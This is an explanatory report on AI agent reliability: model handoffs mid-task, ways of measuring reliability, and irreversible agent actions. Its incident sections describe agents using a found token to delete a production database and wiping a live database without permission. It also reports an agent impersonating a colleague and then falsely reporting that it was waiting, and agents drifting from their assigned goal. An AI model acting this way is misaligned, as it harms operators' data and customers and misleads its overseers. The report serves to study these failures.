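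A safety fallback happens regardless of any of this, and may come while the stronger model is still identifying the problem.

### Anchoring on inherited work

The most popular explanation for the losses is anchoring, in which the incoming model stays close to the approach it inherited even though it would have chosen a better one itself. This fits Ganz and colleagues' finding that a strong model did better when they removed the weak model's record but left its files in place.

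Removing the record also shortens the prompt, however, and long prompts alone can make models less accurate. In the Claude pair, the effects of the record's length and content are hard to separate. Haiku had taken 25 to 94 steps before the change, and a summary of them worked about as well as no record. In the GPT pair, length is unlikely to be the cause, because Luna had taken only 7 to 12 steps. A summary hardly helped there, while removing the record more than doubled the quality recovery, to 84%. Something in the content of Luna's record probably misled Sol, even in summary.

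Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested for anchoring more directly by showing models one or two failed attempts at a problem and asking them to check these before solving it. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. Labelling the attempt as wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, the new answers were closer in structure to the failed attempt than answers produced from scratch were. This may explain why telling Opus that another model had done the earlier work helped so little.

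The effect varied widely between models. On one small set of hard problems, a single failed attempt reduced the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 52% to 17.5%, but that of GPT-5 only from 88.8% to 88.1%. Anchoring on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem may therefore be less of a danger with today's best models. However, an agent's trajectory is much harder to check than a single solution, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both newer than GPT-5.

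A model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will resist being misled by reasoning it inherits. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, inserted reasoning about an unrelated question into the reasoning of 15 open models, using problems that each model could normally solve. On a shared set of questions, the best model at mathematics, AM-Thinking-32B, recovered in only 33.4% of cases, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4%. An unrelated question is a cruder distraction than a plausible wrong theory, but the result is a reason not to choose a fallback model by its benchmark scores.

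A model can also inherit a wrong goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to reduce emissions. GPT-4o-mini gradually shifted towards reducing emissions. Newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps when they worked alone. But when they took over after GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

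In a related test, several models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. They had understood their instructions but still treated part of the previous agent's work as settled. The ranking of models is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs, and the experiment used ten runs per model and a single history in which a weak predecessor had drifted from its instructions. Still, it shows that a model that follows instructions well when working alone won't necessarily follow them after a handoff.

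A model that continues its own work can get just as stuck in a bad approach as a replacement would, so it probably doesn't matter much which model made the mistakes. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-4B continued its own failed reasoning on competition problems. In the examples shown, it often reached the right answer when it resumed from an early point, but rarely from a late one. Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that a fresh agent running on the same model lost nothing if it received the complete record.

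### Habits, missing reasoning and unfamiliar tools

A history also affects how a model works when the earlier results were fine, so anchoring on mistakes can't be the whole explanation. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed models between the sessions of longer projects in shopping, travel planning and web research. When a large Qwen model took over from a small one, it both mentioned the budget and checked its purchases less often, almost as rarely as the small model did. The small model became more careful when it inherited the large one's history. Performance also got worse for the large model and better for the small one. In the shopping tasks, the small model succeeded about 35 percentage points more often with the large model's history than with its own.

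The effect was smaller but still present in cases where both histories had the same pattern of successes and failures. Histories with matching outcomes can still differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the habits caused the change in performance. But a model seems unlikely to learn to make checks from a long record of skipping them.

The same experiments give the best evidence on how a model performs when the previous model's reasoning is missing. Choi and colleagues used open models, whose reasoning they could read and delete. When the small Qwen model took over from the large one, deleting the large model's reasoning reduced the average success rate from 28.6% to 12.5%. When the large model took over from the small one, deleting the small model's reasoning made little difference (23.7% with it and 25.3% without).

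Missing reasoning therefore looks like a serious problem mainly when a weaker model takes over. Anthropic's fallback creates this situation because its API removes Fable 5.1's earlier reasoning before an Opus model continues the work. The size of the loss may be quite different for Opus, which is far more capable than a 4-billion-parameter model and can reconstruct more of the missing reasoning itself.

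In the AgentBaton results, Qwen usually did better with the full record in its prompt when continuing work by Kimi or GLM, which expose their reasoning. When continuing work by GPT-5.6 Sol, which hides its reasoning, it often did better with a log file. Li and colleagues suspect that missing reasoning also explains this difference, but they did not test the idea by hiding Kimi's reasoning as well.

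Another explanation is that models are trained to use different tools and conventions. Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. A model needs more reasoning and makes more mistakes when it has to use the unfamiliar format, so the programming tool Cursor gives each model its own tools and instructions. After a change of model, though, the history still contains calls to the previous model's tools. Cursor therefore tells the incoming model that it is taking over and warns it not to call tools it doesn't have.

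Heule and Katz give no measurements. Mismatched tools can't explain much of what Ganz and colleagues found, since the two models in each pair came from the same company and used the same tools and prompts. The problem may be worse when work passes between models from different companies, especially in a harness that doesn't adapt to the model. Cursor advises staying with one model for a conversation unless there is a reason to switch.

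Anchoring best explains why strong models underperform after weak ones, and the loss of the strong model's reasoning best explains why weak models do worse when they receive only its files. This suggests passing on a strong model's full record and trimming a weak one's. Choi and colleagues tried this in projects where two models alternated, with three handovers. Whenever the strong model took over, they summarised only the weak model's sessions. In all 16 combinations they tested, this worked better than passing on everything, and in one it raised the success rate from 27.5% to 46.1%. They compared only ways of handing over, so the result doesn't show how three changes of model compare with none.

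### Changes that nobody has tested

Most of the pairs in these experiments are far apart in ability, whereas a provider that repoints an alias usually replaces a model with a slightly better one. The closest evidence comes from a small part of the study by Khraishi and colleagues, in which Gemini 3 Flash took over from Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored 1.5 points lower on CoQA and 1.0 higher on Multi-IF than when it continued from its own history, and neither difference was significant at the 95% level. Choi and colleagues found that habits also pass between a Qwen and a Gemma model of roughly similar size. Two models of equal ability could still design a program differently, and a change halfway through might leave half of each design, but there is no good measurement of how often this happens.

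Ganz and colleagues also changed models only at an unusually favorable time, when the outgoing model's last action was complete and its result was in the record. In real use, a model may become unavailable just after the harness has sent a command and before anybody knows whether it worked. An operator with one large task would also want to know how often a change turns a success into a serious failure, and an average over 500 bug reports doesn't show that.

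None of the three main experiments measured irreversible damage either. A benchmark such as SWE-bench runs tests on the final code, in an environment that the researchers can delete afterwards. An incoming model that wipes a folder and then restores it gets the same score as one that never touched the folder.

In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had six models take over unfinished work from GPT-5 in 739 artificial tasks. They checked whether the models kept earlier commitments and noticed which operations were already complete. For example, if GPT-5 had already updated a customer's address in a simulated order service, the next model should not update it again. Even with the full history, the best model, GPT-5.4, met every requirement in only 57.9% of tasks. The comparison between models was probably not entirely fair, because GPT-5.4 had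 also helped to write and select the tasks.

On the tasks with tools, GPT-5.4 met 97% of the individual requirements when it received a structured note, and Kimi K2 met 82%. These scores also reflect errors other than repeated operations, and they weight every requirement equally, even though repeating a refund pays the customer twice while repeating an address update leaves the address correct.

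## How is the reliability of a long task measured?

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its intended job for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply this definition to AI and argue that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. A benchmark that counts a repeated refund and a repeated change of address as equally serious errors is a poor guide to whether an agent can safely run a payment system.

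The claim that a refund agent is "99% reliable" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that fewer than 1% of tasks end in a wrong, duplicate or unapproved payment when the agent handles English-language requests for less than $200 with a named model, prompt and set of tools. Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable methods as failures, so an agent that pays the right amount without authorisation has failed, while one that notices it lacks information and asks a person has succeeded. A benchmark that checks only the final result would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

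The evidence is valid only while conditions stay much the same. When the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, Pan and colleagues want operators to document the change and retest whatever it affects. A safety fallback in the middle of a task changes the model, and tests of each model working alone don't cover a task that one starts and the other finishes.

### A better model still needs its own tests

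Operators may object that the new model is an improvement, so the old model's record should count in its favour. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much it should count. They had in mind software such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, but the mathematics is general. If the old system's probability of failure is known to be $p_A$, and an assessor has confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse, the expected probability of failure of the new one satisfies

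$$\mathbb{E}[p_B] \le 1 - (1 - p_A)\,c.$$

Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 tasks and the assessor is 95% confident that the new one is at least as reliable. The upper limit on the new system's chance of failing a task is then about 5.1%, or 51 times the old failure rate. Almost all of it comes from the 5% of doubt. The assessor has no evidence about how bad the new system would be if it were worse, so the limit assumes it would always fail. A few successful tests would rule out that worst case, but a small doubt about the replacement can still matter more than a long record for the original.

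They also show that the old record can mislead even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse. For example, engineers might believe that an old program fails on either half of all tasks or one in 1,000, and that both are equally likely. The engineers know that the new program is no worse, and it passes 100 tests. If they start from the same odds for the new program, the tests practically rule out the bad case and leave an expected failure rate of 0.1%. But the improvements may have turned a program that fails on half of all tasks into one that fails on one in 100. Such a program is harder to detect because it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, and the expected failure rate is then about 0.36%.

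### Multiplying the steps

The simplest model of a long task is a series, in which every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent and step *i* succeeds with probability $p_i$, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$R = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.9% raises that to about 90%. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.99% of the time.

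A handoff can also fail. If 95% of handoffs succeed, a single one lowers the 90% chance of success to 86%. If a flawless model takes over halfway through, the chance is still only about 90%, because its perfect second half barely makes up for the risk of the handoff. A better model can help more when each step is less reliable. At 99% per step, the same switch would raise the chance of success from 37% to 57%.

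The series model can predict completion rates surprisingly well. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models complete 45 audit workpapers, each graded on about ten criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 95.8% of the criteria on average. The series model therefore predicts that 65% of its workpapers (0.958 to the tenth power) would have no errors, and 69% had none. Gemini 3.8 Flash satisfied 87.9% of the criteria, which predicts 27%, and 27.5% of its workpapers had no errors. The criteria apply to a finished document rather than to steps in a sequence, but the results show how an agent can get nearly everything right and still often fail the task.

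The model assumes that an agent cannot recover from a failed step. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Repairing errors at this rate therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many, except at steps the agent cannot undo.

The available evidence on recovery is discouraging. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but none of the responses removed the problem.

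In another trajectory, an agent needed a repository address from a colleague, Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

We can't calculate how often agents recover from their mistakes from these figures, because the researchers looked only at failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed and fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded, so it would not be in the sample. The study does show that having the evidence in the record is not enough for an agent to recover.

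### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

A series of equal, independent steps implies that an agent is as likely to fail in the last minute of a task as in the first. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that AI agents behave roughly like this. Radioactive atoms also have a constant risk of decay, so by analogy each agent has a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon $T_{50}$. Its chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

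$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one day's work succeeds a quarter of the time on two days' work. Under this formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

METR's data didn't fit this perfectly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than three. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the risk change over time:

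$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

When the shape $\kappa$ is 1, this model is the same as Ord's half-life model, in which the risk of failure stays constant throughout the task. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found shapes between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for humans. Because of this finding, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

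Declining risk shortens the estimated horizon at very high reliability. For GPT-5, METR's type of curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. A constant risk gives about two minutes, and a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 gives about seven seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull and METR curves fit the data about equally well, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

The risk may not decline within a task. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on the hard half of its tasks and 1,000 minutes on the easy half. It succeeds on about 75% of ten-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, it would succeed on 56% of 20-minute tasks, but it succeeds on 62% because it still completes almost all the easy ones. The agent seems to get more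 reliable as it works, although its risk is constant within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. If the risk is constant, two successes on a one-hour task should be about as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that risk falls within a task. In the newer of two datasets, nine of the ten leading models seemed to become more likely to fail as they went on. But none clearly did when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, so this result is also uncertain.

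The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao found a case where this kind of assumption is false. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to carry out a chain of simple calculations using two lists of numbers. It got every step right in 697 of 800 runs of a 24-step version. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step version, it got them right in only 573 of 800 runs. Gpt-oss-20b had an even larger drop when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the drop with Qwen and about half with gpt-oss, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen.

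These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be very different for a frontier agent. But an operator should not predict errors on a long task by scaling up the error rate from short ones. In the same experiment, Qwen returned to its short-task error rate when Zhao gave it the second half as a separate task with the correct intermediate value. Splitting a task may therefore make its steps more reliable, provided somebody can check the intermediate value.

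### Once in eight, or eight out of eight

Agents can appear reliable because researchers let them try several times. If *p* is the chance of success in one run and the runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries, and pass^k is the chance of succeeding every time. For an agent that succeeds in 70% of runs, pass@8 is 99.99%, but pass^8 is about 6%.

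Pass@k is useful if a program can pick out the good result and the failed attempts do no harm, as when an agent proposes several fixes for a bug. It is the wrong measure for an agent that processes payroll every month. Researchers can't calculate either figure if they run each task only once, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes as too common.

Real runs are not independent. In Huang and colleagues' audit tests, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69.2% of single runs. If runs were independent, it would have passed all eight attempts on about 5% of tasks, but it did so on 44.4% (20 of 45). Claude Fable 5.1 passed all eight on 31.1% of tasks, against a predicted 3.5%. As in METR's repeated runs of GPT-5, the failures cluster on certain tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends treating a gap between the predicted and actual figures as a warning that runs share some hidden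 condition.

This clustering is good for an operator whose task is one of the 20, but if the task is among the hard ones, trying again is less likely to help than the average suggests. The clustering also weakens the case for having one agent check another. If two agents each miss 10% of errors and fail independently, only 1% of errors get past both. But agents running on the same model tend to miss the same errors, which is why Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence of independence. A different model might therefore make a better checker, even if changing the model that does the work is a bad idea.

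### Twelve measures of an agent

A success rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve metrics in four groups. They tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and handling files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, such as refunds and booking changes.

| Group | Test | Main results |
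|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task | Whether a model succeeded still varied a lot between runs |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, and tool faults with a probability of 20% | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many did worse with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent rates its own confidence after each task | Average confidence is now closer to the real success rate, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling which tasks they had failed |
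| Safety | A language model looks for broken rules and rates the harm | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The researchers measure consistency of outcomes by giving each task a score of $(2p - 1)^2$, where *p* is the share of its runs that succeed, and averaging the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed and one fails. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

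Over 24 months of model releases, the combined reliability score rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues published the conference version after readers found a mistake in their original consistency calculation. It includes models as recent as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not Fable 5 or GPT-6.

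The combined score matters more to some operators than to others. Part of it measures whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order and uses similar amounts of time and money. This consistency matters for an audit, but it makes no difference to a customer owed a refund whether the agent looked up the order before or after the policy. The study also used only one harness per benchmark. The finding about confidence is more worrying for unattended work, because an agent that can't detect its own failures can't reliably ask for help when it needs it.

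None of the twelve metrics involves a change of model during a task, but the one for robustness to faults would be easy to adapt. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate with faults by the success rate without them, and cap the result at 1. An operator could do the same with and without a forced change of model halfway through, but would have to remove the cap because some changes improve the work.

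### What 300 clean runs prove

If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes 300 test runs without failure is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so after 300 clean runs we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 2,995. If one trial fails, ruling out 1% takes 473 trials. Eight successes out of eight, the best possible result in the audit tests, are still consistent with a failure rate of 31%.

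Opus 5.5 cost $3.30 per run in those tests, so 299 runs would cost about $1,000 and 2,995 runs nearly $10,000. A company can afford this for an 11-minute workpaper that it will use thousands of times, but doing that many runs is much less practical for a database migration that takes an agent two days and will happen once.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Thirty tasks run ten times each are not 300 independent trials, because the agent may happen to be good at those 30. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the related concern that assuming independence makes reliability claims too optimistic.

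Model changes make the problem worse because they are rare. If 5% of runs include a fallback, 300 runs without a failure contain only about 15 with a fallback, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 18% in such runs. An agent with an excellent overall record could still fail at one handoff in six. To learn more, testers have to force a model change in every run, preferably at different points, because a handoff just after a payment is riskier than one between two customers.

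Testers can also look for failures where they are most likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models' failures on school mathematics problems follow systematic patterns, so sampling all inputs equally wastes most of the effort. The models were small, and the problems were variations on fixed templates. With an agent, testers may not know in advance where failures are likely.

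### Failure lists, alarms and error budgets

Engineers usually use failure mode and effects analysis to find weak points before anything goes wrong. They list each way the system could fail, with its cause, warning signs, severity and a control. For a refund agent, one entry might be that a model taking over the task pays a customer twice. The cause is a crash between the payment and the record of it, the warning sign is a second request for the same order, and the control is to check with the payment service before paying again.

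With an agent, the list has to include the harness and the provider as well as the model. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one agent team and found that in 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labels in the original dataset attributed most of these failures to other agents. A team that relied on those labels would have tried to improve an agent that wasn't the cause.

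An operator can track failed tool calls, human corrections and requests for help, and raise an alarm when they drift, as a factory does with measurements from its production line. Small changes take a long time to detect this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67%, at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about 3,760 independent runs before the change and as many after it. Recording the model's name at every step detects a substitution much sooner, but it won't reveal a change in the software around the model.

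Clustered failures can also create false trends. Between 2017 and 2019, Waymo's self-driving cars in California seemed to leave autonomous mode slightly less often per mile each month, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for clustering, the trend was indistinguishable from chance. An agent's failures likewise need to be measured as a rate, such as failures per hour of work or per tool call, since a count of incidents may rise only because people use the agent more.

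Software companies often manage reliability with an error budget, the number of failures that a target allows. A target of 99.9% over 10,000 tasks allows ten failures. If a new model causes eight of them in a week, the team stops making changes until it finds out why. This works well for failures that are about equally serious and that somebody can repair, such as a slow reply or a report that needs redoing.

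A failure budget works badly when one failure can outweigh all the others. A company could accept ten badly worded emails in 10,000 tasks, but not ten deleted customer databases. Pan and colleagues therefore multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, but the result depends heavily on how severity is scored. On Rabanser and colleagues' scale, a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. They leave safety out of their combined score so that rare disasters don't get lost in a good average.

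## Which actions cannot be undone, and what has gone wrong?

How severe a failure is depends largely on whether anybody can undo it, and at what price. There are roughly four degrees.

| Degree | What happens afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undone at no cost | The earlier state comes back in full almost at once | An agent overwrites a file, and the owner restores the old version from the version history |
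| Restored at a cost | The earlier state comes back, but this takes work or money, and recent changes may be missing | A company rebuilds a deleted database from last night's backup |
| Compensated for, but not undone | The action stands, and somebody offsets its effects | A shop refunds a wrong charge, or sends a correction to a misleading email |
| Permanent | Nobody can reverse the effects or make up for them | An agent publishes a company's secret source code |

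An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with the means and time available. Actions in the last two rows are always irreversible. Those in the second row can be too, for example when rebuilding a database takes three days and the company needs it tonight.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm by agents on a single scale. A fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. A single score makes cases easy to sort, but it combines the size of the harm with the difficulty of undoing it. An email that misspells a customer's name is irreversible but hardly matters, while deleting the customer database is serious even if a good backup restores it within an hour.

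### The same action in different surroundings

How easily a cryptocurrency transfer can be undone depends on who controls the receiving wallet, as two cases show. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to close one trading position. The agent also moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, from one of the user's wallets to another. The user had not authorised this transfer but still owned the money and could presumably move it back. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* describes a trading agent that misread a request for a small transfer and sent everything it held, about $250,000 in tokens, to a stranger, who was the only person able to return it.

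Deleting a database can likewise be anything from a nuisance to a permanent loss. The data can be recovered if a copy exists that the agent cannot also delete, restoring from that copy works, and somebody notices the loss before the copy expires. Suppose a host keeps deleted data for 48 hours. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data is gone.

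Unnoticed errors in data are harder to undo than deletions. A company soon notices a missing database because its business stops, but a wrong account number in a supplier list can go unnoticed until every backup contains it too. Once the company has sent a payment to that account, restoring the list doesn't recover the money.

### The PocketOS database, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. The agent that deleted it was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. This is the best-documented case of the year because both the founder of PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts.

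In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway. This required a token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it could also be used to delete anything in the account. One request deleted the live database, which Crane says took nine seconds.

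Railway required no confirmation. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab acknowledges that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their minds, while the same request through the API took effect immediately. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project, but concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Either way, PocketOS had left a token on disk that could do far more than manage domains.

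Crane also stresses that the agent had safety rules in writing. When Crane asked it for an explanation, the agent listed the principles it had violated, which Crane calls a confession. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match the process that led to the action. The rule quoted in the confession concerns destructive commands in git, a program for managing version history, rather than storage volumes.

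For more than a day, the loss looked permanent. Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, and the most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

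Railway then recovered the data. Crane posted the news on 27 April in a message that Tom's Hardware reproduced, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case a data centre fails, even for customers who haven't set up backups, and these presumably saved PocketOS's data. The database therefore belongs in the second row of the table, but Saturday's disruption belongs in the third, because recovering the bookings on Monday was too late for customers who needed cars on Saturday.

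Later accounts contain errors. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud, but Crane and Railway agree that it used a Railway token and that Railway hosted the database. Halamish and Tokarev wrote a month after the recovery that some recent data was permanently lost. That was a reasonable reading of Crane's first post, but Crane wrote that post before Railway found the data.

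Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. This protects against the request that the PocketOS agent made, but not against every way of losing a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer posting as docrocket-mad asked for help after a command deleted a group of tables and everything that depended on them. The command left the volume in place, so a delay on deleting volumes would not have helped. Someone replied on Railway's forum that the company could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer asked for an engineer to look again, citing the off-site copies mentioned after the PocketOS case.

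### A live database in a test slot, July 2026

The July case involved a command that does not sound destructive. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. They had connected the agent directly to the site's production database and let it run commands and fix problems with the data's structure without asking.

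The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure and stores them as a series of files called migrations. It ran a command that compares two versions of the structure, which requires a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds from the migrations. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database instead, so Prisma emptied that database and began rebuilding it from an out-of-date set of files.

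The incident took about ten minutes and affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews, nearly 130 entries about tools and 21 configurations for comparison pages. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. Part of the content was restored from backups and data held elsewhere, and the developer had to rebuild the rest.

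A separate test database or read-only access would have prevented the loss. A filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" in the agent's commands would probably have missed the deletion, because it happened inside Prisma.

The account comes from one developer, and no business failed because of the error. But the error resembles the one at PocketOS, if the agent there did expect the deletion to affect only the staging environment, as it said. In both cases, the agent apparently treated a live system as disposable and had credentials that worked on it.

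### Two weaker reports, September and October 2026

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second, far too fast for anyone to read the names. The developer has since deleted the Reddit post the story is based on, so outsiders can't check what the task was, what the agent had permission to do, which safeguard was missing or how many files were recovered. The story may well be true, since an ordinary command can delete files that fast, but we can't draw any conclusion from it about the cause.

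The October case probably did not involve AI. Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, and the agent had deleted the whole season. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, writes that this happened five weeks before the premiere on 22 November. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, relays Aftonbladet's claim that many hundreds of days of work were lost. TV4, the broadcaster, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

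Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error was to blame and no AI was involved. The broadcaster's investigation was not independent, but a programme director, Mia Lindqvist, made the denial on the record, while Aftonbladet relied on unnamed sources. Nobody has published what task the supposed agent had, what it was allowed to do or how fast it worked.

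Lindqvist said that a backup had failed, so the company discovered that it had no usable copy only when it needed one. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but viewers will have to wait until 2027.

### Was a change of model to blame?

Nobody has publicly traced any of these four losses to a change of model. Crane nearly rules one out at PocketOS, insisting that the agent ran on Anthropic's flagship model, not a cheaper one that Cursor had chosen automatically. The July report names only Opus 5. In the OpenClaw email case, Summer Yue blamed compaction.

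These incidents show the damage a wrong irreversible step can do, but they don't show whether switching models is dangerous, because nobody has published a log of which model took each step. A handover note can easily omit which of two databases is the live one, so an incoming model could plausibly repeat the mistake made in April and July. But on the available evidence, the agents in those cases made it without any handover.

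### How many actions are irreversible?

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls in its random sample.

A share that small can still matter in a long task. If each step independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 steps would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible step, and a task of 300 steps would have a 91% chance. In reality, these steps are concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that writes to customers all day may take hundreds of them, while one that edits code in an isolated copy may take none. Operators will learn more by counting the irreversible steps in their own task than by applying the average.

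The 0.8% is also uncertain. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons. Some of the actions were probably tests with no real effects. Because the researchers sampled single calls rather than whole tasks, jobs with many calls, such as long programming sessions, count for more. A single call rarely shows whether a backup exists, so the classifier could easily have misjudged whether a deletion was reversible. Most irreversible actions are harmless, because people generally want them done, as when they ask for an email to be sent.

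Anthropic has published figures that measure actual harm more directly. In May and June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from users who allow the company to analyse their data. Among sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm of at least production-level severity that the user had not explicitly requested. The share was 2.4% where an automated check reviewed the actions instead. These percentages can't be applied to ordinary sessions, because they come only from flagged ones. They also include some repairable harm.

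### Why lists of incidents give no rate

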